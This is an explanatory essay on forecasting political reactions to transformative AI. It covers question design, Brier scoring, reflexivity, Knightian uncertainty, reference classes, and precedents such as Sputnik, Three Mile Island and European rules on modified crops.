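# Forecasting Political Reactions to Transformative AI and Expressing Uncertainty About Them

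## What is forecast and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting political reactions to transformative AI means estimating how publics, parties, legislatures and governments will respond if artificial intelligence changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their responses could range from shifts in opinion to laws, bans, treaties and state control of the companies that build AI. This work draws on political science, research into forecasting tournaments (contests in which people assign probabilities to future events and organizers later score their accuracy) and a smaller literature on the long-run effects of AI. Most public argument about the subject does not include such estimates. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, observe that debates about AI capabilities, adoption and impact "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts",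 and this is at least as true of debates about political reactions to AI.

### What makes AI transformative

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky acknowledged that this leaves a great deal to judgment and added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is that AI could, unaided, do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is that AI could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The third is that an AI-centered technology, such as surveillance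 or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition. Neither definition strictly implies the other. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, writes that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it.

The short and long versions can come true at different times, which is a problem for political forecasting. The long version is mostly about what AI could do. A system able to perform most of the world's jobs would satisfy it as soon as the system existed, when few voters had yet gained or lost anything by it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, therefore separates three moments: when a capability exists, when organizations use it widely, and when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. The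 review also mentions 2024 exercises in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) and with how much time they thought they had.

### Kinds of political reaction

Opinion is the side people take on an issue, and salience is how important they think the issue is compared with others. The two differ widely on AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of people in the United States, Germany and Italy, in which 64% of those who had read no political message beforehand wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Over the last four months of that year, an average of 0.38% of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that computers or advancing technology were the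 country's most important problem, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. A forecast of "public hostility to AI" could therefore be right about opinion but far off on salience.

Votes are harder to interpret. A local ballot measure on a data center is more or less directly about AI, but a vote for a party also reflects views on taxes, immigration and much else, so a forecaster has to say in advance what would count as a vote about AI. Legislation goes through steps with very different odds. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) mentions a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. Such a bill needs only a sponsor to be introduced, but to become law it needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and normally a president's signature. Executive action, such as an order, a licensing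 rule or an export control, can come within days and needs no majority. An international agreement may fail at signature, at ratification or, less visibly, in compliance.

People have also tried to forecast the most drastic kind of reaction, state control of AI developers. In *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy whether the US government would lead a project to build advanced AI or avoid close involvement. Forecasters have far less evidence for this question than for questions about opinion or salience. Polls come out often, so forecasters can start from past results and soon learn of their mistakes. Government takeovers of a leading technology are too rare to provide much history or feedback.

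### From capability to official action

In a simple model, political reactions to AI arise in five stages: AI becomes able to do something new, its use has visible effects, people notice and form a view of the cause, some of them demand that politicians act, and officials act. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describe a "long causal chain" between capability and societal impact, and think technical progress is easier to predict than social effects. Political reactions add more links to the end of that chain.

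AI capabilities must be deployed before they have visible effects, and the speed of deployment is disputed. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted, but they also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. It is also unclear which effects will appear. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while many people had thought AI manipulation of elections was imminent, but it had not materialized at the time of writing.

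People then have to connect the effects with AI, and they may not. Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, give several reasons why workers hurt by technology might blame trade or immigration instead. Technological change is complex and hard to see, conflicts between groups make a more compelling story, and politicians often gain more by talking about other causes. If that is right, someone could predict the job losses correctly and still get the political reaction wrong, because the displaced workers would demand tariffs.

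People also act on their demands less often than they say they will. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of respondents said they intended to sign a Change.org petition about AI and automation. About 3% did so, although the survey gave them the link.

Chueri and Törnberg offer some early evidence of how officials respond to public demand, drawn from more than 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Based on earlier research on automation, they expected a politics of compensation, meaning benefits and redistribution for the people who lose out. In speeches on AI and work, compensation made up 2.3% of the responses that speakers mentioned. Enabling and investing in AI made up 55.2%, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Speeches are not laws, and speakers gave these before anyone knew how AI would affect employment, so the proportions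 may well change. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a given harm will lead to a given remedy.

The chance that all four transitions happen can be low even when each one is likely. If a forecaster gives each transition an 80% chance, conditional on the one before it, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 70% per transition, it is 24%. Officials can also act without waiting for the public, for example by imposing an export control on an AI model, so this product is not the chance of official action. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats societal backlash, accidents, regulation and deliberate slowdown as parts of a coupled system, in which politics may alter the pace of the technology that provoked it. A forecaster who takes AI progress as given and predicts the political reaction from it leaves out this feedback.

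Forecasters usually ground such estimates in a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Past technologies provoked political reactions, most famously when the Luddites smashed textile machines, but none matches the scale and speed that people associate with transformative AI. Karnofsky counts two transitions of that size in about 10,000 years. The agricultural one left no record of public opinion, and the industrial one took generations. Sarma and colleagues conclude that historical analogies are of limited value for AGI. That seems fair for the technology but perhaps too strong for the politics, since voters, parties and courts are not new. How much forecasters can learn from smaller cases depends on which reference class they choose.

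### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecast question must specify a definite event or quantity, a date, a source of evidence and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding what happened. The claim that there will be a backlash against AI can't be scored because it has no date, "backlash" might mean a bad poll or a burned data center, and no one has agreed on who decides whether it happened.

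*What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a prediction-market question copied from a survey by the group AI Digest, is one attempt to measure public concern. It measures how salient the issue is rather than how much backlash there is. The answer is the average of the four most recent months of results, as of December 31, 2025, from Gallup's poll on the most important problem facing the country. If Gallup adds a separate category for AI, the organizers would add the figures together, provided they found no overlap between them.

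The answer to a question can depend on such details. With the same pollster and the same question, the starting value was 0.38% for September to December 2024 and 0.45% for March to December. Epoch AI puts the final figure for 2025 at about 0.625%, again warning that it varies with the averaging period. Traders in the market chose among ranges, with one boundary at 0.5%, and with numbers this small a different averaging rule could plausibly have changed who won. A question can also go unanswered because its source disappears. The same AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models pose through persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025, and the question ended without an answer. A newer question on salience, Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*,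 includes AI by name and extends to January 2028. Its estimate was 11.7% in July 2026.

### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance allows for both outcomes, so neither outcome alone can prove the forecast wrong. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen.

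Calibration by itself is a low bar. Imagine a legislature that passes one AI bill in five. A forecaster who knows only this base rate can say 20% for every bill and be perfectly calibrated, without being able to tell a doomed bill from a likely one. A measure of accuracy should favor someone who can, and the most common one for the purpose is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

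Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability given to event i, and oᵢ its outcome. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% on an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. On an event that does not happen it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Total confidence scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever occurs. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.)

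In the imaginary legislature, forecasting 20% every time gives an average score of 0.16. Suppose a better-informed forecaster can identify the fifth of bills that have a 60% chance of passing and knows that the rest have a 10% chance. One in five bills still passes overall, and this forecaster is no better calibrated, but the average score falls to 0.12.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is smallest when p equals q, and the second reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change. If the true probability is 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while an exaggerated forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25.

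A single outcome reveals little about which forecaster in this example is better. The one who said 90% has a 70% chance of getting the better score, 0.01 against 0.09. The exaggeration worsens the score only in the other 30% of cases, when the scores are 0.81 and 0.49. It takes about 84 independent questions of this kind before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error, a rough threshold for telling skill from luck.

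Political forecasts about AI rarely come in such numbers, and they are seldom independent, because one serious accident or one election could decide a dozen of them at once. The forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and judging it, is often years. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecast of AGI has yet come due, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. The same doubt must apply to any political forecast that presupposes transformative AI.

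### When the question misses the point

A question can be clear and still be about the wrong thing. In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median answer was 50% by 2030 among both the experts and superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

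The ruling follows from the criteria, and bending them afterward would have been worse. Still, most people asking whether governments will restrict powerful AI would surely count the June directive, and a forecaster who expected early, forceful intervention gets no credit for it. Criteria can also be too easy to meet. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms need criteria they can verify, so they must define AGI by tests that are narrower and easier to pass than most conceptions of it, which probably makes the predicted dates too early. A political question that counted any law mentioning AI as a "crackdown" would have a similar fault.

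Question writers can reduce the problem by asking about several events related to the same concern, such as restrictions before release, restrictions after release and restrictions on foreign users. They can also leave room for judgment. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to decide questions that have no clear source for resolution. Such a council could have ruled on government intervention in general, including the June directive, but forecasters would then have had to predict the council's opinions as well as the government's actions.

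## Arguments about whether political reactions can be predicted at all

A question can have excellent resolution criteria and still be impossible to answer in advance. People who doubt that anyone can predict the politics of AI argue that errors may build up along a chain of guesses, a published forecast may change the outcome, and a handful of officials may decide the matter for reasons outsiders can't see. Some economists go further and deny that unprecedented events have probabilities to estimate.

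### Compounding uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a country will pass a major AI law within five years. The forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance, and gives the law a 60% chance if progress is rapid and a 25% chance if it is not. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.) The chance of the law is the average of the two conditional chances, weighted by how likely each case is:

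0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32

The result looks more exact than it is, because nobody has firm grounds for the inputs. If the chance of rapid progress is anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the chance of the law given rapid progress is anywhere from 30% to 90%, the result ranges from about 26% to about 58%. A skeptic can fairly object that the same reasoning could have produced many figures other than 32%.

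The errors do not necessarily multiply. One of the inputs varied by 60 points but the answer by only 32, because a weighted average always lies between the two numbers it averages. The probability of a chain in which every step must happen, such as the one from capability to official action, can fall below the probability of any single step. The range from 26% to 58% is also not a confidence interval, because the answer reaches each end only when both inputs are at their extremes. Someone who thought all the values in both ranges equally likely, and the two inputs independent, could still give a single answer of 35.5%.

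The input that stayed fixed, the 25% chance of a major law without rapid AI progress, matters more than either of the others. Starting from the original numbers, a one-point change in the 25% moves the answer by 0.8 points, while a one-point change in the 60% moves it by 0.2. If the 25% could be anything from 10% to 40%, the full range widens to between 12% and 65%. A world without rapid AI progress is close to ordinary politics, and past legislation is more informative about this input than about the other two. A forecaster who spends all their effort on AI timelines may be neglecting the most important input.

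Timelines are hard to settle. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labor was 2116. They also warn that the outputs of timeline models depend heavily on the assumptions used, so people who start from different assumptions may be largely unpersuaded by the results. How much this uncertainty affects a political forecast depends on the gap between the law's probability with rapid progress and its probability without it, which is 35 points here. If the law were about equally likely either way, the date of AGI would hardly matter to the forecast.

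Varying the three inputs cannot reveal errors in the exercise's structure. The exercise allows only two speeds of progress, though real progress is not limited to two, and it leaves out the possibility that an early law might slow progress down, so the real uncertainty may well be wider than 12% to 65%.

### Reflexivity

Predictions about people can change what those people do, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), gives the classic account of this effect, which is called reflexivity. In Merton's main example, depositors hear a false rumor that a bank is insolvent and make it true by rushing to withdraw their money. A second example is closer to AI politics. Two nations that believe war between them is inevitable arm against each other, and the arms help bring on the war. Merton mentions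 the opposite case only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behavior so much that it does not come true.

Suicidal prophecies seem to make it impossible to publish an accurate forecast. Suppose a private poll suggests that 60% of voters will back a measure to restrict data centers. The pollster publishes the figure, some supporters decide they don't need to vote, and the measure fails. If the pollster allows for this and publishes a lower figure, voters react to that figure too, and each further adjustment changes their reaction again.

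The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in an article on election polls the same year, showed that there can be a way out. As *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, explains, it was this regress that had first led people to think correct public prediction might be impossible. To see how it can end, let P be the published forecast and v the resulting vote, both in percent, and suppose that in the range that matters

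v = 60 − 1.5 × (P − 50)

A forecast of 50% then has no effect on the vote. Each point above 50 lowers support for the measure by 1.5 points, and each point below raises it by the same amount. If the pollster publishes 60, the vote is 45. If the pollster corrects the forecast to 45, the vote is 67.5, and if the pollster corrects it again to 67.5, the vote is about 34. Each correction makes the next error larger. But a published forecast of 54 would be accurate, because it would produce a vote of 54.

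Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that such a figure exists under two conditions. The outcome must stay within limits, as a percentage does, and it must vary continuously with the forecast. On a graph of the vote against the forecast, with both axes running from 0 to 100, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the vote equals the forecast.

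Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster might never learn the correct figure even though it exists, because that would require knowing the whole reaction to the forecast, including how far people believe it. If voters in the example reacted half as strongly as the pollster thought, publishing 54 would produce a vote of 57. In more complicated settings, a correct prediction may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found this in a model of a market economy under uncertainty, except when the prediction was based on a very narrow class of data.

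Continuity is probably the condition that AI politics is most likely to break. Technology companies might, for example, lobby against an executive order only when the published chance of the order is above 50%. If their lobbying cuts the true chance from 70% to 30%, any forecast of 50% or less is too low and any higher forecast is too high, so the forecaster has no correct probability to publish. Millions of voters with different thresholds would smooth out such a jump, but a few lobbyists and one president might not.

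The accuracy of a public forecast also depends a lot on whether people go along with it or against it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. The complacent voters are hermits. In Palacio-Vera's model, if a group has enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe it. This result is less reassuring for AI forecasts, because people in the model revise their expectations after each forecast error, while a country may decide only once whether to nationalize its AI companies. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, it can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible.

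Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a case of successful tracking. Sarma and colleagues describe how the semiconductor industry adopted it as a baseline for planning, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep to its pace. Governments that race for advanced AI because they expect their rivals to race would also be trackers.

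At least one AI forecast is known to have reached a senior official. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published *AI 2027*, a scenario depicting a race between the United States and China toward superintelligence. They wrote that they hoped the events would not happen. The following month, US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it, which Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well.

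The interview shows that Vance read the scenario, but not that he or anyone else in the government acted differently because of it. Vance clearly had other influences too. In the same interview, according to Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025), he looked forward to moral guidance on AI from Pope Leo. Even the direction of any effect is disputable. A reader frightened by the scenario might favor a slowdown, which would make it a suicidal prophecy, while a reader struck mainly by how close behind China was might favor going faster, as in Merton's arms race. The AI critic Gary Marcus takes the second view in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, arguing that many of the scenario's talking points caught on in Washington and that such material helps the companies racing hardest.

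Kokotajlo's group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for delaying superintelligence to 2040 through an international agreement. Kokotajlo told Axios it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that would probably not listen. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Anyone forecasting its adoption has to account for its promoters' efforts, which may depend on the forecast.

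Reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on its own outcome, is a real difficulty only when the forecast reaches people who are able and motivated to change that outcome. Most forecasts about AI politics have no such audience, but scoring becomes unreliable for those that do. If a widely read 80% forecast that a bill will fail prompts the bill's supporters to get it passed, the forecaster gets a bad Brier score of 0.64, even though 80% may have been right until the forecast was published. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argues that philosophers were too quick to dismiss the problem as minor, and redefines it in terms of probabilities. That approach seems right for these forecasts, which may shift the odds without deciding the result.

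### Discretion

In May 2026 Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that technology billionaires had convinced President Trump to back off an executive order on AI, although much of Trump's movement favored regulation. Three weeks later his administration issued its June directive on Anthropic's models. Even perfect knowledge of American opinion on AI would have helped an outsider little in predicting either decision.

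Aggregates such as opinion or vote shares are easier to predict than one person's decision, because individual quirks cancel out. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 60% chance of supporting a law, the share who support it will have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A single official with the same 60% chance will either support it or not, so the standard deviation is 49 points. A forecaster who knows as much about the official as about each of the 1,000 people will therefore predict the official's decision much less accurately than the group's level of support.

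The cancellation works only for influences that differ from person to person, but people also share influences such as news coverage, recessions and party leaders. If the correlation between any two people's answers is just 0.05, the standard deviation of the share rises to about 11 points, and polling more people barely reduces it. An AI disaster would be a shared influence. So although large numbers are a good reason to expect steady opinion in ordinary times, they are a much weaker reason to expect it during a rapid transformation.

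American presidential elections show that a political outcome can be easier to predict than the shifts in opinion that precede it. Gelman and King note in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections* that Michael Dukakis led the polls by 17 percentage points at one stage of the 1988 campaign and then lost by 8. Yet political scientists could predict election results from information available beforehand. Forecasters of AI politics lack a comparable record of past cases, and expertise may add little to forecasts of social trends in general. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* found that social scientists were, on average, no more accurate than simple statistical models.

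Some discretionary decisions are still easy to predict. If a president has promised to veto a bill that the president's party and donors all oppose, a veto may be 95% likely, which makes it much easier to forecast than the winner of a close election. Decisions are harder to predict when the pressures on an official are so nearly balanced that a phone call can change the outcome, or when the official knows things that the forecaster does not. Such decisions are common in AI policy, where the technology is new and parties have had little time to commit to positions.

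A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about many officials at once. If each of 20 governments independently has a 10% chance of banning some use of AI this year, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will, though nobody could say which. This figure also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Governments copy one another, which makes both no bans and a wave of bans more likely than the calculation implies.

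### Probability or deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight would have objected to attaching probabilities to events that will happen once or never, as all these examples do. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Risk covers cases where people can calculate the odds, as with dice, or find them from many similar cases, as an insurer does. A situation is uncertain when it is so nearly unique that no valid group of similar cases exists. Knight allowed that people still form estimates under uncertainty, but held that these differ in kind from measured odds. The first government decision on whether to take over an AI company that can automate most work would be a clear case of Knight's uncertainty.

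John Maynard Keynes reached a similar view through logic. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he treated probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion, and held that this relation often has no numerical value. In a 1937 article he listed some matters for which there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability, including the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention, both of which have something in common with political reactions to AI.

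John Kay and Mervyn King revived the argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). One of their examples against using numerical probabilities is the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Before the raid, advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound ranged from well under half to 95%. President Obama, who received these estimates, later complained that the probabilities disguised the uncertainty. Kay and King think leaders in such a position do better to ask what is going on and choose a course that will hold up under several answers than to argue over a percentage.

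In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Frank Ramsey, a younger colleague of Keynes at Cambridge, argued that probability could be a person's degree of belief, shown by the odds at which they will bet, and did not have to be a fact about the world or about logic. A person can have such odds for any event, even a unique one, and the odds only have to be consistent with each other. Someone's odds are inconsistent if, for example, they will pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an AI treaty is signed by 2030, and 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is not, because they spend $1.10 and get back $1 either way. Leonard Savage went further in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), proving that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms of consistency acts as if they had a single probability for every event and were maximizing expected utility.

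These results address Knight's complaint less directly than their admirers sometimes suppose, because a person's odds on an AI treaty can be perfectly coherent and still have nothing to do with whether one is coming. Savage also thought the theory was suited to "small worlds", in which a person can list all the relevant possibilities in advance. A transformation of society by AI is very far from being a small world.

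The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman gives a more practical defense in *War and Chance* (2019), a book on probability in foreign policy. Friedman accepts that such probabilities are subjective, but argues that leaders cannot decide whether a risk is worth taking without some view of how large it is. If advisers avoid saying how likely they think success is, leaders still judge the odds, but less openly, and nobody can check that judgment later. On this view, the spread of estimates before the bin Laden raid was useful because it showed Obama how much the advisers disagreed. Researchers can also check the calibration of forecasts about wars and elections even though each is unique in some respect, but a good record there may not carry over to transformative AI.

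Imprecise probability is a position between these camps. Peter Walley developed it at length in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A forecaster with poor evidence gives a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, or keeps a set of probability distributions and reports what they have in common. For the AI law, such a forecaster might say 26% to 58%. They would buy a ticket on the law with a one-dollar payout for less than 26 cents, sell one for more than 58 cents, and do neither at prices in between.

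Whether a range of 32% to 50% is precise enough depends on the decision. Suppose a company would lose $10 million if the law passed while it was unprepared, and preparation would prevent the whole loss. If preparation costs $2 million, it is worthwhile at any probability above 20%, so the company should prepare, and narrowing the range would not change that. If it costs $6 million, the threshold is 60%, so the company should not prepare. If it costs $4 million, the threshold is 40%, which falls inside the range, so the company cannot decide from this forecast alone.

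Defenders of single numbers reply that the company must still choose whether to prepare. If it prepares, it acts as though the chance were at least 40%, and if it does not, as though the chance were at most 40%, so it might as well think about the number. The philosopher Adam Elga raised another objection in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010). Suppose a forecaster is offered two bets in turn. The first loses $10 if the law passes and wins $15 if it does not, while the second wins $15 if the law passes and loses $10 if it does not. Together they win $5 whatever happens. Yet a forecaster whose range is 12% to 65% may refuse both, since the first loses money on average at 65% and the second does at 12%.

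The reply is a strong one, but its conclusion goes too far. A single choice shows at most whether the company puts the probability of the law above or below some threshold. The company might also prepare out of caution, without believing that the law is likely, because it could survive wasting $4 million but not losing $10 million. It may also be able to wait, or to spend a little on finding out more. And a forecaster who knows that both of Elga's bets will be offered can accept both.

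Sarma and colleagues prefer to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimize around. They compare this to defense planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. That is sensible when preparation costs little relative to the harm. But no government can prepare for everything, so its planners must at least judge some contingencies more likely than others when choosing which to fund. A rough range is often enough for that. Where it isn't, better evidence may be worth paying for, as the company's $4 million decision suggests.

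## Historical precedents and what they can show

Earlier technologies and shocks are the obvious evidence for forecasting AI politics better than by guessing, but they are easy to misuse. The past contains a precedent for almost any prediction, and people remember the famous cases partly because something dramatic followed.

### The reference class problem

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), John Venn pointed out that every individual thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. An insurer would estimate a much lower chance of living to 61 for a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis if it grouped him with other people who have the disease than if it grouped him with other Englishmen of his age. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works for insurers, but for transformative AI the narrowest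 class has only two members by Karnofsky's count, so a forecaster has to widen it, and there are many ways to do so.

Many philosophers regarded the reference class problem as a defect only of the theory that defines probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that rival theories have it as well. Ramsey's theory avoids it only by accepting any consistent set of odds. If the theory also requires beliefs to fit the evidence, a person has to decide which evidence is relevant, so the problem returns. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The probability of a ban on AI, given that AI is like nuclear power, may be well defined even if the unconditional probability of a ban is not. This approach at least makes forecasters state their comparison, though a government still has to judge which comparison holds.

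The choice makes a great difference for AI:

| AI classed with | What governments did | What this suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Regulated prices and extended supply | Slow adoption, utility-style rules, hardly any bans |
| Nuclear power | Licensed every plant; Italy and Germany eventually closed all of theirs | Strict licensing, and bans in a few countries |
| Modified crops | The US approved them readily; the EU approved no new ones for over five years | Rich democracies that disagree for decades |
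| Social media | Did little for about a decade, then passed laws on content and children | A long delay, then rules on particular harms |
| Pandemics | Closed schools, businesses and borders within weeks | Emergency powers and relief spending |

A forecaster can combine the classes, but has to choose how to weight them, and history does not determine the weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a large democracy halting new AI releases within ten years is 5% if AI is like electricity, 10% if it is like social media, 40% if it is like nuclear power, 50% if it is like modified crops, and 70% if it is like pandemics. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 35%. If electricity gets 60% of the weight and the others get 10% each, the estimate is 20%. If modified crops get the 60% instead, it is 42.5%.

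It probably makes more sense to choose a reference class for each question than one for AI as a whole. Electricity, for example, may be a good guide to how fast companies adopt AI but not to how security officials treat it.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Within a year the United States had created the Advanced Research Projects Agency and NASA, and Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorized roughly $1 billion over four years, much of it for science, mathematics and foreign languages.

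American officials had foreseen much of this. In a National Security Council paper of May 1955, they predicted that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige, and warned that a Soviet success might weaken other countries' will to resist communism. A 1946 RAND study had compared the likely repercussions of a satellite to those of the atomic bomb. The American and Soviet governments had both announced satellite plans in 1955, so the launch itself did not greatly surprise specialists.

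The strength of the reaction to Sputnik was harder to predict, even for those closest to the event. Five days after the launch, President Eisenhower said it had not raised his apprehensions "one iota". *Pravda* gave the news modest space at first and ran a banner headline only after the foreign reaction was clear.

The content of the education law would have been easier to guess than its timing. Federal aid to education had stalled in Congress for years over segregation, church schools and the fear of federal control. In the summer of 1957, a House subcommittee was holding hearings on student aid. After Sputnik, a Senate aide, Stewart McClure, suggested presenting the stalled proposals as a defense measure. An observer who had listed the stalled bills that summer would have had a fair idea of what might pass after a shock, without knowing that one was coming.

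Sputnik is a poor basis for estimating how often such shocks matter, because an estimate would also have to count the supposed Sputnik moments that had little effect. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen called a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment" in January 2025, but in the following year Congress passed nothing comparable to the laws it passed in 1958 after Sputnik.

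### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed no one, but 65,000 people joined an anti-nuclear rally in Washington that May, and 200,000 protested in New York in September. In an entry for a 2022 essay prize on the arrival of AGI, Klee uses the accident as a model for AI. Klee calls the accident the turning point for the nuclear industry and expects a similar AI mishap to bring regulation that delays AGI by decades. Klee therefore proposes cutting the chance of AGI by 2043 from the prize organizers' 20% to 2%, but doubts that anyone could justify such exact figures.

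American orders for new reactors fell sharply before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, they peaked at 41 in 1973, fell to two in 1978 and were zero in 1979. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, the cost of a reactor had more than doubled, and the average time needed to build one had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* dates the last construction start before a long gap to 1977, two years before the accident.

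A forecaster in early 1979 could have used these figures to predict almost no new orders, even without an accident. The rise in costs was public knowledge long before then. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission reported a "rapid escalation" in the cost of nuclear plants before Congress abolished the commission in the mid-1970s. The commission blamed changing regulations, slow licensing, late equipment and a shortage of skilled workers, among other things.

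The accident still mattered. Power Magazine reports that by 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, and attributes this to both the industry's finances and public opposition after the accident. The two causes can't be separated cleanly, because regulation is part of both, and stricter rules had been raising costs since before 1979. Nuclear power's share of American electricity nevertheless rose from about 12% at the time of the accident to about a fifth in the early 1990s, as utilities finished many of the plants they had begun.

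Klee's revision from 20% to 2% implies that a halt prevents nine out of ten of the cases in which AGI would otherwise have arrived by 2043. A single precedent could hardly support a figure that high, even if the accident had clearly caused the halt in reactor building. The history better supports a weaker claim, that an accident does the most damage to an industry already in financial trouble. A forecaster can check whether AI companies are in such trouble when an accident happens.

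### Modified crops in Europe and the United States

Companies began selling genetically modified crops on a large scale in the mid-1990s. American regulators treated them much like other crops. By 2000 farmers in the United States were planting modified varieties on about half their soybean acreage and a quarter of their corn acreage, and both shares later passed 90%. The European Union approved no new modified crop from October 1998 until May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged this at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. European farmers still grow very little of their crop acreage with modified varieties. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half did.

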